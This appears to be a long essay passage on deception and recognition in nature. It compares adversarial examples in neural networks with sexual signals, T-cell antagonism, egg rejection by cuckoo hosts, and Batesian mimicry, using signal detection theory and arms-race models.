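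The complaint about simplicity weakened in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks, which had the same problem despite their many layers and far greater number of connections. Adversarial examples and hidden preferences both arise because success on familiar inputs does not determine how a system responds to most others. An attacker follows the gradient to find a change that raises the receiver's response, and a mutation that gives a male a longer tail can have the same effect.

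Adversarial examples also differ from exaggerated tails. An adversarial example has to stay within a perturbation budget, whereas a tail can grow as long as the male can carry. The attacker wants to change the label, while the male may want a stronger response of the same kind. Arak and Enquist's argument therefore predicts only that some signal, possibly a very odd one, will do better than the familiar one, not that an invisible change could turn one category into another. Conversely, the discovery of adversarial examples in image classifiers doesn't show that female birds' tastes arose the way Enquist and Arak proposed.

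### Receivers that evolve too

A receiver that never changes is easy to exploit. Enquist and colleagues simulated a game in which signallers and receivers both evolve. The receiver chooses how much effort, x, to make on the signaller's behalf. The signaller gains x and the receiver gains x − x², so the receiver does best with an effort of ½, while the signaller always does better with more. Signallers can evolve different appearances, and each receiver has a separate response to every appearance.

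Receivers' effort settles at ½ when only one appearance is possible, but with two or more it never settles, and the more appearances there are, the further it is pushed above ½. Selection doesn't act on a receiver's response to an appearance that no signaller is using, so mutations can change that response freely. Eventually some unused appearance would draw too much effort, and a signaller that acquires it by mutation spreads quickly. Receivers then evolve to respond less to it, while their responses to other appearances drift.

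A separate response for every appearance is unrealistic, so Enquist and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that generalises from one appearance to another. This weakened the manipulation but did not eliminate it. Receivers reached the best effort when the signallers stopped evolving, while signallers became better at manipulation when only the receivers stopped. Receivers with more receptors were on average easier to manipulate. Extra receptors may help with a known task, but they also increase the number of ways a signal can vary. Finer senses alone may therefore not protect a receiver, though this evidence comes from one simulated game with small networks.

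In the game, the receiver also never has a good reason to stop responding, because some effort always benefits it. But mimics often give their receivers nothing, and a receiver that gains nothing should ignore the signal. In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, Krakauer and Johnstone (1995) studied when receivers ignore signals, using neural networks as receivers that evolve along with the signals.

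When signals were costly to produce, honesty and exploitation persisted together. The cost kept signals informative enough to be worth responding to, but signallers could still profit for a while from any bias in the receivers. Each bias disappeared soon after signallers began to exploit it, and selection and random drift kept producing new ones. When signals cost nothing, honesty collapsed. Receivers rapidly evolved to ignore the signals, and their hidden preferences shrank, leaving signallers much less to exploit.

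Exploitation in this model therefore depends on some signals being honest. A receiver can escape by ignoring the signal, but it then loses the benefit of the honest signals. The result also explains why a weakness can persist even though no particular exploit lasts. New deceptions keep appearing, so a biologist who looked for one stable deception would miss the weakness.

### Birds that look bigger

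In *Sensory cheating*, Laan and de Polavieja (2018) used deep networks to study contests in which two animals judge each other's size and the smaller one retreats, so that each gains by looking bigger than it is. They pasted a model bird into 40,000 images of natural scenes, varying its height, position, angle and brightness, and trained a network to estimate its height. Then they changed the bird's markings step by step, following the gradient towards a greater estimated height.

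Laan and de Polavieja tried birds of three sizes, and all of them came to look considerably bigger to the network. Their edges became more prominent, their centres darker, and their colours unlike anything in the training images. Markings developed against one network also worked on four separately trained networks and on one with a different kind of artificial neuron, but not on a barely trained network. This suggests that the markings exploited something the networks had learned to use to estimate size, rather than an accident of one set of weights. Some further adjustment produced markings that exaggerated the bird's size at every viewing distance.

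Yet the largest bird still looked largest and the smallest still looked smallest, perhaps because a bigger body has more room for misleading markings. A receiver that only needs to know which of two birds is bigger would therefore lose nothing, even though every height it estimated was wrong. This holds as long as all the birds carry such markings, as they did in the simulation, where the three sizes of bird changed together. A small bird with new markings might well look bigger than a plain bird slightly larger than itself.

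The study partly answers Dawkins and Guilford, since its network could handle a fairly realistic visual task. But the receivers did not evolve, and calculation, rather than mutation and selection, changed the birds. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that the bright colours of male guppies may partly be adversarial examples aimed at females, but this is still a guess.

### Immune cells

The closest mathematical link between evolved recognition and adversarial examples comes from T cells, immune cells that must respond to a few foreign molecules among a great many of the body's own. Molecules that bind to a T cell's receptors are called ligands, and foreign ligands tend to stay bound longer. The cell can't time each ligand separately, so it relies on totals across all its receptors. Adding certain harmless ligands can stop it from responding to a foreign one that is present, an effect called antagonism.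 Some researchers have proposed that HIV exploits this effect.

Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, treat antagonism as an adversarial attack. In their family of models, bound ligands both activate the cell and repress it. If Lᵢ is the number of ligands with binding time τᵢ, and all ligands attach at the same rate, the cell's score is

T = Σ Lᵢτᵢᴺ / Σ Lᵢτᵢᵐ,

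where N and m describe how steeply activation and repression rise with binding time, and N is the larger. With a single kind of ligand, L cancels and the score is τᴺ⁻ᵐ. The cell can then judge binding time without being misled by quantity. In a mixture the quantities no longer cancel, and an attacker can use this.

In this example, whose figures are only illustrative, N = 4, one foreign ligand binds for 10 seconds, and the cell should respond to anything that binds for over 8 seconds. The attacker adds either 100 ligands that bind for 1 second or 10 that bind for 7 seconds. Neither kind would trigger the cell by itself.

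| | Score needed | Foreign ligand alone | With 100 weak ligands | With 10 near-threshold ligands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 512 | 1,000 | 92 | 425 |
| m = 3 | 8 | 10 | 9.2 | 7.7 |

The cell with m = 1 misses the foreign ligand in both cases, and the weak ligands do more damage. Each weak ligand adds almost nothing to activation but a little to repression, and these small contributions add up. An imperceptible change to every pixel defeats an image classifier in the same way. Rademaker and colleagues show that the correspondence is exact. When they applied the gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues to simple models of this kind, the resulting attack was a large number of weakly binding ligands.

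The cell with m = 3 gives so little weight to short binding times that the weak ligands no longer stop it from responding. It has the same receptors as the other cell but perceives better under this attack, so the weak ligands were a misleading cue. But ten ligands just below the threshold still defeat it. Rademaker and colleagues found that the strongest antagonists for such cells lie close to the decision boundary, which agrees with experiments on real T cells.

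They then applied the cells' defence to networks that read handwritten digits, filtering out small contributions before they could add up. The filter removed the faint perturbations spread across the whole image. The attacks that still worked made larger changes to fewer inputs, as with the cells.

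## When accepting some fraud is the best policy

A receiver that makes the best possible use of its evidence may still accept most of the fakes it meets. A stricter rule catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine signals, and when fakes are rare, the harm from those rejections can outweigh the benefit of catching more fakes. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how strict the rule should be. Engineers devised it to pick out messages from noise, and biologists later applied it to animals that must tell their own eggs, nestmates or prey from something similar.

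### Finding the best threshold

Suppose a bird compares each egg in its nest with its memory of its own eggs and perceives a mismatch of x. Its own eggs vary, so they produce some mismatch too. Let own(x) be how likely one of its own eggs is to produce mismatch x, and foreign(x) how likely a foreign egg is to do so. A fraction p of all eggs are foreign. Rejecting a foreign egg brings a gain of b, and rejecting one of the bird's own brings a loss of c.

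Rejecting eggs with mismatch x pays when the total gain, p·b·foreign(x), is larger than the total cost, (1 − p)·c·own(x). This is the earlier rule for unequal costs, turned round to state when to reject:

foreign(x)/own(x) > (1 − p)c / (pb).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the egg's appearance suggests that it is foreign. The right side is the strength of evidence the bird should require. This threshold rises when fraud is rarer or false alarms do more harm, and it doesn't depend on what the egg looks like.

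If mismatch follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) for both kinds of egg, each one unit wide and with centres d units apart, the likelihood ratio is e^(dx − d²/2). This rises steadily with x, so the rule comes down to one acceptance threshold, measured from the centre of the bird's own eggs:

x* = d/2 + (1/d)·ln[(1 − p)c / (pb)].

The numbers in this example are made up, with d = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.5. The last column counts a loss of 3 for each foreign egg accepted and 0.5 for each own egg rejected.

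| Share of eggs that are foreign | Best threshold | Foreign eggs accepted | Own eggs rejected | Average loss per egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.87 | 65% | 3% | 0.07 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8% | 45% | 0.23 |

The two hosts have the same eyesight and face the same fakes, but the first accepts most foreign eggs and the second accepts almost none. If the first host adopted the second's threshold, its average loss would rise from 0.07 to 0.23. Accepting every egg would raise it only to 0.09, so the first host would do better rejecting no eggs than using a threshold that strict.

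Sharper perception helps both hosts, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. If d doubles to 3, a host using the best policy at p = 3% still accepts about 17% of foreign eggs.

### The reed warbler's sums

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik did a similar calculation for real reed warblers in 1996, using measured error rates. A warbler that accepts every egg raises four young if its nest has no cuckoo egg and none if it has one. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg removes the wrong egg 30% of the time and raises no young. The other 70% of the time it removes the right egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5 of the three eggs the cuckoo left behind. It therefore raises an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 young.

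The rejecter also loses some of its own eggs when there is no cuckoo egg. Davies and his colleagues assumed that it makes mistakes at the same 30% rate and loses 1.2 eggs per mistake, so it averages about 3.6 young instead of 4.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo egg in the nest | 4 | 3.6 |
| Cuckoo egg in the nest | 0 | 1.75 |

Rejecting gains 1.75 young in a nest with a cuckoo egg and loses 0.4 in a nest without one. If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, accepting and rejecting break even when p × 1.75 = (1 − p) × 0.4, which gives p = 19%. Using the unrounded figure of 3.64 would give 17%. Britain's 6% rate of parasitism is well below either threshold, and the warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs.

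The calculation is cruder than the threshold model, because in it a rejecter acts in every nest, however the eggs look. A real warbler could wait until an egg looked badly wrong, which would make rejection worthwhile at a lower rate of parasitism. So 19% is best treated as a rough guide.

The warblers do respond to risk, as the theory requires. When the experimenters put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of well-matched model eggs rose to 56%. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it; if they always laid, the warblers should have rejected every time. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–97, and rejection of poorly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies thinks rejection fell too fast for genetic change, which suggests that individual birds adjusted their behaviour.

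### Testing the theory on other animals

In 1989, the biologist H. Kern Reeve developed six general models of acceptance thresholds for different situations, such as a guard at a nest entrance or a female searching for one mate. In some, the threshold affects how often the receiver meets each kind of individual. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work and found 45 that had drawn a hypothesis directly from it. Results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, disagreed in 9.1% and partly agreed in the rest. Honeybee guards, for instance, let in more bees of every kind when nectar was plentiful and robbery did less harm.

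This is a good record, with some reservations. Reeve was one of the reviewers, and the review was not a formal meta-analysis. More than three quarters of the 45 papers tested the same model, which covers guards whose threshold does not affect whom they meet. In 43.2% of the papers the cues changed along with the threshold, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the threshold alone.

Paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp species admitted more strangers and also turned away more nestmates, although they should have become stricter towards intruders. Moving the threshold for acceptance can only trade one of these errors for the other, so the wasps must have become worse at telling nestmates from strangers. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may have been interfering with the wasps' recognition.

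### Why not learn what a chick looks like?

Even reed warblers that reject odd eggs never reject a cuckoo chick. Lotem (1993) argued in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* that learning to recognise chicks would do these birds more harm than good.

Many hosts learn what their own eggs look like from their first clutch. If a cuckoo lays in that clutch, the host learns both kinds of egg and accepts both from then on, which is a limited mistake. Learning to recognize chicks the same way would be riskier, because by the time the host sees a cuckoo chick, its own brood is gone. If the first brood had a cuckoo, the host would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would reject its real young for the rest of its life.

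A simplified version of the argument shows how lopsided this is. Let q be the chance that any given brood contains a cuckoo, and let s be the value of abandoning a cuckoo chick early, measured as a fraction of a normal brood. In each later brood, a learner gains s if its first nest was clean and this one has a cuckoo, which has probability (1 − q)q. It loses a whole brood if its first nest had a cuckoo and this one is clean, which has probability q(1 − q). The net effect is

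q(1 − q)(s − 1).

This is negative whenever s is less than 1, however common cuckoos are. s is normally less than 1 because rejecting the cuckoo chick cannot bring back the lost brood. It saves only effort and perhaps some time for another attempt.

The argument applies only to hosts that learn to recognise chicks from their first brood. A bird that hatched with a fixed idea of what its young should look like would not run this risk, and some hosts of other parasites do reject foreign chicks. The argument also fits a wider pattern that Davies describes: parasitic chicks resemble the host's young mainly when the two grow up together. In that case the host can still learn what its own chicks look like, so rejecting foreign chicks can benefit the host and the parasite needs a disguise.

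### Printed wasps and hungry birds

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection by looking like one that predators avoid. Many hoverflies are striped like wasps, some very accurately and others so roughly that a person can tell them from wasps at a glance. Biologists have long wondered why the rough mimics don't either evolve a closer resemblance or get eaten.

The threshold model offers one possible answer, with the predator as the receiver, the hoverfly as the mimic and the wasp as the original. A miss is leaving a hoverfly alone, which loses the predator a meal, and a false alarm is attacking a wasp, which may get it stung. If half of all wasp-like insects were harmless and a sting were five times as bad as losing a meal, a predator with d = 1.5 should leave about 63% of the mimics alone. These numbers are again only illustrative. Another possible answer is that predators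 can't see the difference between hoverflies and wasps.

Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, tested this with artificial insects. They scanned a common wasp and three kinds of fly: one that looks nothing like a wasp, a moderately good mimic and a very good one. They used software to blend each fly with the wasp in steps of 25%, changing shape, colour, pattern and size together, and 3D-printed the results in full colour. To a human eye, the closest blends looked more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does.

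The predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. The researchers glued the printed insects to the lids of small dishes, with a mealworm under each plain fly and nothing under each wasp. On the first day the tits showed no preference. After three weeks, 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeding station had a fly on the lid.

The researchers then set out 49 dishes at each station. Of these, 17 held wasps and no food, and 32 held mealworms under plain flies, real mimics or blends. After about ten days the tits were opening wasp dishes significantly later than every other kind, including blends that were 75% wasp, so they could tell even the closest mimics from wasps. They still opened the 75% blends later than the less wasp-like ones, although both held the same food. Signal detection theory predicts this, because the more an insect resembles a wasp, the more likely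 it is to be one.

Conditions favoured the birds, because the insects sat still, side by side, and a wrong choice wasted only the time needed to flip a lid. The result also comes from only three feeding stations in one wood. But it shows that great tits can tell rough mimics from wasps, which is enough to reject the idea that these mimics survive because birds can't.

A second experiment used a harder set of insects. At three of six feeding stations, the researchers trained tits to avoid two species of wasp instead of one. At all six, the new food-bearing insects either blended the two wasps or exaggerated the features that distinguish one from the other. This time the birds started out choosy and became less so over about ten days. They even distinguished less between the plain fly and the common wasp, which appeared in both experiments, than birds had in the first. At least five birds took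 part in both experiments and presumably could still tell a fly from a wasp. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the birds were less motivated to try because they found the new task hard. They are cautious about this explanation because many of the other birds were different and the experiments ran in different winters.

Other predators were easier to fool. Mantises treated a blend that was half fly and half wasp much as they treated a wasp, and crab spiders seemed to do the same. Only the 75% blend was fully protected from jumping spiders, which have excellent eyesight. The samples were small (eight mantises, for example), and the researchers trained these animals differently, prodding them with a printed wasp to teach them to avoid wasps. A rough mimic may therefore be good enough if mantises are its main predator, even where it would not fool great tits.

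An experiment with domestic chicks helps to explain which faults in mimicry persist. The chicks' hesitation before pecking an insect depended mostly on its colour, less on its size, and still less on its shape and pattern. A hoverfly with the right yellow but the wrong stripes might therefore lose little protection.

Predators can also attack cautiously, taste the prey and drop it if it is toxic, an option the threshold model leaves out. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* describes this as a way for a bird to get more information once mimics have made a warning colour unreliable. A host bird unsure whether an egg is its own has no equally easy test.

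### Unable or unwilling

A receiver that accepts a fake may be unable to tell it from the original, or it may perceive a difference and not act on it. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, treat the response as a separate part of recognition. The response depends on how far the perceived cues differ from what the animal expects. In the threshold model, d represents the receiver's ability to perceive a difference, and the position of x* represents its willingness to act on it.

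An experimenter needs both error rates to separate a host's eyesight from its strictness. Each rejection rate corresponds to a distance along the bell curve, and d is the difference between the two distances. In the example above, the lenient host rejects 35% of foreign eggs and 3% of its own, while the strict one rejects 92% and 45%. Both pairs give d = 1.5. An experimenter who counted only accepted foreign eggs would wrongly conclude that the lenient host had worse eyesight.

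Another way to separate them is to keep the fake the same and vary the risk of rejecting it. Davies reports that reed warblers reject every well-matched egg that appears before they have started laying, when any egg in the nest must be foreign and they can't throw out one of their own. They reject such eggs far less often once they have started laying.

The Daurian redstart, a cuckoo host in north-eastern China, is the clearest case of unwillingness to reject foreign eggs. It pecks at foreign eggs but never at its own, so pecking shows that a bird has recognised an egg as foreign. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, describe an earlier experiment in which all the redstarts that recognised a foreign egg threw it out when the risk of parasitism was high, but only half did when there was no risk.

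Experience can have a similar effect. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a blue model egg into the nests of 18 grey bushchats, which also lay blue eggs. Only one bird rejected it. They gave 11 other bushchats an obviously foreign white egg first. All 11 threw it out, and six then rejected the blue egg as well. The white egg may have signalled danger and led the birds to lower their threshold for rejecting eggs. But these birds also met the blue egg later in incubation, after more time to study their own eggs, so their ability to tell the eggs apart may have improved too.

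Accepting a foreign egg is not always a sensible response to risk. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that these warblers accepted all the eggs that closely matched their own, even before they had laid any. One explanation in the paper is that mistakenly rejecting one of their own eggs would do more harm than accepting a parasite's. This cannot fully explain why a bird with no eggs in its nest accepts one. The bird may be unable to recognise the egg as foreign, or it may follow a fixed rule that usually works. Some hosts also accept eggs that look nothing like their own, perhaps because they have not yet had time to evolve a defence.

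Better senses or new evidence would help a receiver that can't detect fraud. A receiver that already has the evidence but is unwilling to act on it will do so if fraud becomes more common or false alarms become less harmful.

### When the adversary responds

The analysis so far treats p as given, but an adversary can change it by choosing when and whom to attack, and by attacking more often when attacks succeed.

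Cuckoos lay in the afternoon, and Davies found that reed warblers were more likely to reject a well-matched egg if it appeared at dawn, when the warblers themselves lay.

Cuckoos may also choose which nests to target. Some Daurian redstarts lay blue eggs and others lay pink. The local cuckoos lay pale blue eggs, which pink-laying redstarts reject more often than blue-laying ones do. In *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023) found cuckoo eggs in 19.3% of blue clutches and 7.9% of pink ones. They then placed two unattended nests, one with blue eggs and one with pink, beside each of 134 active redstart nests. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups of three, and 20 of the 22 eggs were in blue clutches, compared with about 12 expected if cuckoos laid at random.

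Wang and Liang objected, in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching*, that redstarts with pink eggs might have thrown out cuckoo eggs before anyone checked the nests. This could explain part of the difference in natural nests, but it does not easily explain the count of 11 blue to one pink in unattended nests, where no owner could reject eggs. Zhang and colleagues replied, in *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness may explain variation*, with video of two cuckoos from two groups of nests. This evidence is weaker, because both cuckoos visited more than one nest before laying, but one then laid in a pink clutch. Two earlier experiments with other hosts found no preference for matching eggs, so the preference may not be general.

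The average rate of fraud is a poor guide for lenient receivers if an adversary targets them. Suppose the host in the first example sets its threshold for p = 3%, and cuckoos then concentrate on hosts like it until its own p is 30%. Its average loss rises to 0.59, whereas a threshold set for 30% would have kept the loss to 0.23.

Adversaries can also improve their fakes. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, criticise threshold models for treating the cues as fixed. In their own model, the receiver and the original invest effort in making recognition accurate, while the mimic invests effort in making it fail. At equilibrium, the receiver chooses correctly with probability T/(T + M), where T is what the original gains from correct recognition and M is what the mimic gains from an error. If M is three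 times T, the receiver is right a quarter of the time.

Surprisingly, the receiver's own stake does not affect accuracy, because if the receiver tries harder, the original reduces its effort by the same amount. This result assumes that one party's effort can fully replace the other's, and it applies poorly to eggs, because the mother bird is both the receiver and the maker of the originals. But it still shows that stable failures of recognition can arise without any fixed limit on perception.

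Finally, the amount of fraud may depend on how much of it succeeds. Davies describes a model by Takasu and colleagues in which cuckoos multiply while hosts accept their eggs. Rejection then spreads among the hosts, the cuckoos decline, and parasitism may become too rare for rejection to benefit the hosts. The result can be a lasting mix of hosts that accept cuckoo eggs and hosts that reject them.

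In the earlier example, suppose forgers break even when half their eggs succeed. At p = 3%, hosts using the best threshold accept 65% of foreign eggs, so fraud grows. At p = 30%, they accept 8%, so it shrinks. Fraud levels off at about p = 5%, where the best threshold accepts half of foreign eggs and the average loss is 0.11. If every host instead kept a slightly stricter threshold that accepted 49%, forgers would fall below break-even and eventually die out. The only remaining loss would be from false alarms, about 0.035 per egg.

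So the best response to the current rate of fraud can lead to three times the losses of a policy that takes the forgers' response into account. The better policy is hard for natural selection to maintain, because once forgers are rare, each host gains by being less strict. A company that sets one threshold for all its users could keep to the better policy if forgers could not improve their fakes. But it would have to keep rejecting genuine cases, as overly cautious AI defences do, even when hardly any fraud was left to justify it.

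## Why defences lag behind attackers in nature

Under the threshold model, a receiver has already adjusted to the fraud it faces, but many animals may not have. The dunnock, one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, lays plain turquoise eggs, while the cuckoos that use its nests lay densely spotted, pale brown ones. The dunnock accepts these eggs, although cuckoos parasitise it about as often as they do hosts that reject odd eggs. Either accepting them is the dunnock's best option, or it has not yet evolved to reject them.

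### Lives, dinners and rare enemies

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), described escalating "arms races" in which an adaptation in one lineage can lead to a counter-adaptation in another. One of their explanations for why one side might get ahead was the life–dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while the fox only risks missing a meal. Selection should therefore act more strongly on the rabbit, and prey should tend to stay ahead.

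In 1982 Dawkins proposed the rare-enemy principle, which holds that selection acts only weakly on a defence that an animal seldom needs. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a given rabbit may seldom meet a fox, but every fox has to catch rabbits.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model. Their populations stay constant in size, and an animal's fitness is proportional to its lifespan. Prey die from predation or from other causes, and predators die from failed hunting or from other causes. If p is the proportion of attacks that succeed, the strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small favourable change in p. The formulas for predator and prey look different, but both simplify to

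strength of selection = (share of deaths that depend on p) / p.

That share is the fraction of prey deaths caused by the predator, or the fraction of predator deaths caused by failed hunting. Since p is the same for both, selection acts more strongly on the side with the larger share.

Suppose there are 100 rabbits for every fox, and each fox kills 50 rabbits a year (the figures are made up), so foxes kill rabbits at a rate of 0.5 per rabbit per year. If other causes kill rabbits at a rate of 2, foxes account for 20% of rabbit deaths. If hunger accounts for 40% of fox deaths, selection acts twice as hard on foxes as on rabbits, even though a fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only a meal. With 20 rabbits per fox and the same number of kills per fox, foxes would account for 56% of rabbit deaths, and selection would act harder on rabbits.

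McLean and colleagues also modelled predators and prey that both evolve running speed, with the faster animal winning each encounter. When prey were numerous enough, predators became so much faster than prey that almost every attack succeeded. Prey never gained an equally large advantage, because selection on predators becomes intense when they rarely eat. The model leaves out any disadvantage of being fast, which in nature would probably slow or stop the evolution of greater speed.

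In brood parasitism, the rare-enemy principle can easily outweigh the host's larger loss in a single encounter. A pair of reed warblers that accepts a cuckoo egg loses a whole brood, while a cuckoo whose egg they reject loses one of the eight or so she lays that season. But every cuckoo depends on fooling a host, and most warblers never have a cuckoo egg in the nest. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* describes the same imbalance for parasitoids, insects whose young grow by consuming a host.

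In Britain, reed warblers accept 81% of cuckoo eggs, and cuckoos parasitise 6% of warbler nests. If the warblers accepted 80% instead, cuckoos would raise about 1.2% fewer young, but the average warbler would raise only about 0.06% more, even if each rejection saved a whole brood. By this rough estimate, a small change in acceptance matters about 20 times as much to the cuckoo as to the warbler. At the 22% rate of parasitism once seen at Wicken Fen, it would matter about five times as much.

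Stronger selection doesn't guarantee faster evolution, because the rate also depends on how much heritable variation a species has and how quickly it breeds. Weak selection can still produce good defences given enough time, and reed warblers have evolved egg rejection.

### Lag or equilibrium

According to the evolutionary lag hypothesis, hosts that accept foreign eggs would do better to reject them but have not yet evolved to do so. The necessary mutation may not have arisen, or it may still be spreading. According to the equilibrium hypothesis, acceptance is already the best response because rejection would do hosts more harm than good. Davies reviews the evidence for each and concludes that both probably occur in nature.

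Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Evolution of Host Defensive Behavior*, provide a way to separate them. They follow the numbers of cuckoos and hosts together with a gene that makes hosts reject cuckoo eggs. As in the reed warbler calculation, rejection pays only when parasitism is common enough. If cuckoos lay in a fraction q of nests, and a pair that rejects loses a fraction r of its brood to mistakes and broken eggs, the gene spreads only when

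q > r.

Cuckoos can parasitise a host indefinitely without the host evolving a defence, as long as parasitism harms the host less than rejection would. A lack of defence therefore doesn't prove that cuckoos began using the host only recently.

The conditions for permanent acceptance may be narrow, however. With the survival and breeding rates that Takasu and colleagues used, and r at 5%, cuckoos die out if each female can find fewer than about 3.3 nests a season while cuckoos are scarce. If she can find more than about 4.1, cuckoos become common enough for rejection to spread. Permanent acceptance is possible only between these figures. Doubling r to 10% raises the upper limit to about 5.4.

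The most direct test would be to measure q and r in a host that accepts foreign eggs. If q stayed above r for many generations, acceptance could not be an equilibrium of this kind. But r is hard to measure in such a host, because birds that never reject eggs make no rejection errors to count. Researchers have therefore compared hosts with longer and shorter histories of parasitism instead.

The brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, has spread widely over the past two centuries as people cleared forests. Grassland and scrub birds are old hosts, while many forest birds are new ones. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein in which old hosts rejected more eggs than new hosts did, even after allowing for the damage cowbirds do to each. Among old hosts, the species that lost more to cowbirds also rejected more eggs, but new hosts showed no such relationship. This is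 good evidence for lag, because rejection by hosts at equilibrium should not depend on how long they have faced the parasite.

Other comparisons are less decisive. Davies classes hosts as acceptors if they reject fewer than a quarter of poorly matched eggs. By this measure, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts are acceptors, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Cowbirds may have more new hosts, which have had less time to evolve defences. But Takasu later showed that a parasite with many hosts can also reach an equilibrium in which some hosts reject and many accept, because rejection by the worst-affected hosts reduces the number of parasites facing the rest.

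Some hosts accept parasitic eggs that are easy to tell from their own. The Jacobin cuckoo lays in about one in five bulbul nests, according to National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes "meh"*. Its egg is white and twice the size of the bulbul's speckled brown ones, so bulbuls that reject it should rarely reject their own eggs by mistake. But a bird that cannot remove a large egg has to abandon the nest to be rid of it. Accepting the egg can then be the better choice if some of the bird's own young will survive beside the parasite and a new nest is unlikely to succeed. Davies gives this explanation for cowbird hosts whose bills are too small to eject the parasite's thick-shelled egg.

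Parasites can also make rejecting their eggs more harmful to the host. Davies cites experimental evidence that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs.

### The azure-winged magpie

The best-known case of people observing a host acquire a defence comes from Japan. Nakamura (1990), in *Brood Parasitism by the Cuckoo Cuculus canorus in Japan*, reports that cuckoos and azure-winged magpies expanded their ranges until they overlapped. In most regions, cuckoos started using magpie nests 10 to 15 years later. They began in about 1975, and in one local population they eventually parasitised 79.6% of nests.

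At first the magpies did not reject cuckoo eggs. Takasu and colleagues report a rejection rate of 34.7% in a population with about 15 years of exposure and 41.7% in another with about 20. Because the populations are different, these figures don't show how fast either one changed. But Nakamura studied six regions for more than ten years and found that magpies became more aggressive towards cuckoos and rejected more eggs within a decade (*Dynamic relationships between the Common Cuckoo and a new host*, 1998). The defence came too late in one region, where the magpie population was wiped out. In two others, magpies recovered after cuckoos declined.

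The magpies may have kept an old ability to reject eggs and learned when to use it, rather than evolving a new one. Jiang, Liang and Zhang (2025) describe this view in *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*. It holds that rejection rose too fast for genetic change. They tested magpies in north-eastern China, where they had found no natural parasitism in at least three years. Magpies at 28 of 31 nests rejected a quail egg, so an ability can evidently persist where there is little current need for it.

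Speed alone doesn't rule out genetic change, though. With 80% of nests parasitised, pairs that accept cuckoo eggs average a fifth of a normal brood, so a pair that rejects them with little harm to its own brood raises almost five times as many young. Under the rules of Takasu and colleagues' model, a gene for rejection that a few magpies already carried could become common within ten years. To separate the two explanations, researchers could raise magpies from parasitised and unparasitised Japanese populations under the same conditions and test them with foreign eggs. A difference between the groups would point to genetic change.

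A defence against crude fakes may also fail against better ones. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*, found that magpies at three sites rejected nearly all red and blue model eggs. At one site, Wuhan, another parasite, the Asian koel, had laid in 10 of 242 magpie nests. The magpies rejected none of the koel eggs, which look much like magpie eggs to the human eye.

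### Obstacles to a better defence or a better disguise

A host can sometimes escape a mimic by changing its own appearance or smell, but it may need that appearance or smell for something else. Castillo, Wurdack and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for a chemical arms race between cuckoo wasps*, studied wasps that stock their nests with paralysed prey. Female cuckoo wasps sneak into these nests to lay their eggs, and avoid detection by imitating the oily hydrocarbons on the host's skin. Hosts that hunt bees and other wasps coat their prey in similar hydrocarbons to keep off mould, so they can't change the mixture much without spoiling their larvae's food. Hosts that hunt beetles don't coat their prey, so they are freer to change their hydrocarbons.

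If hosts have been evolving away from their mimics, cuckoo wasps should match beetle hunters less closely than they match bee-and-wasp hunters. This was true on one statistical measure, which scores the separation between two groups of profiles, with 1 meaning no overlap. Beetle hunters and their parasites all scored above 0.99, while bee-and-wasp hunters and their parasites scored between 0.66 and 0.93. But a more direct measure of chemical distance showed no significant difference, with averages of 0.58 and 0.57. The study also covered only five species of cuckoo wasp, and those that parasitise beetle hunters are all close relatives, so shared ancestry could explain part of the pattern. The results give modest support to the idea that a mimic benefits when its host can't change.

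Attackers can also lag behind defences. In *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels*, Nahid, Fossøy and colleagues (2021) measured koel eggs from the nests of three host species in Bangladesh and found no evidence that the eggs were matched to each host's own. The paper's rejection rates come from an earlier experiment with blue and brown model eggs.

| Host | Nests parasitised | Model eggs rejected |
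|---|---|---|
| House crow | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| Common myna | 33.6% | 0% |
| Long-tailed shrike | 55.6% | 75% |

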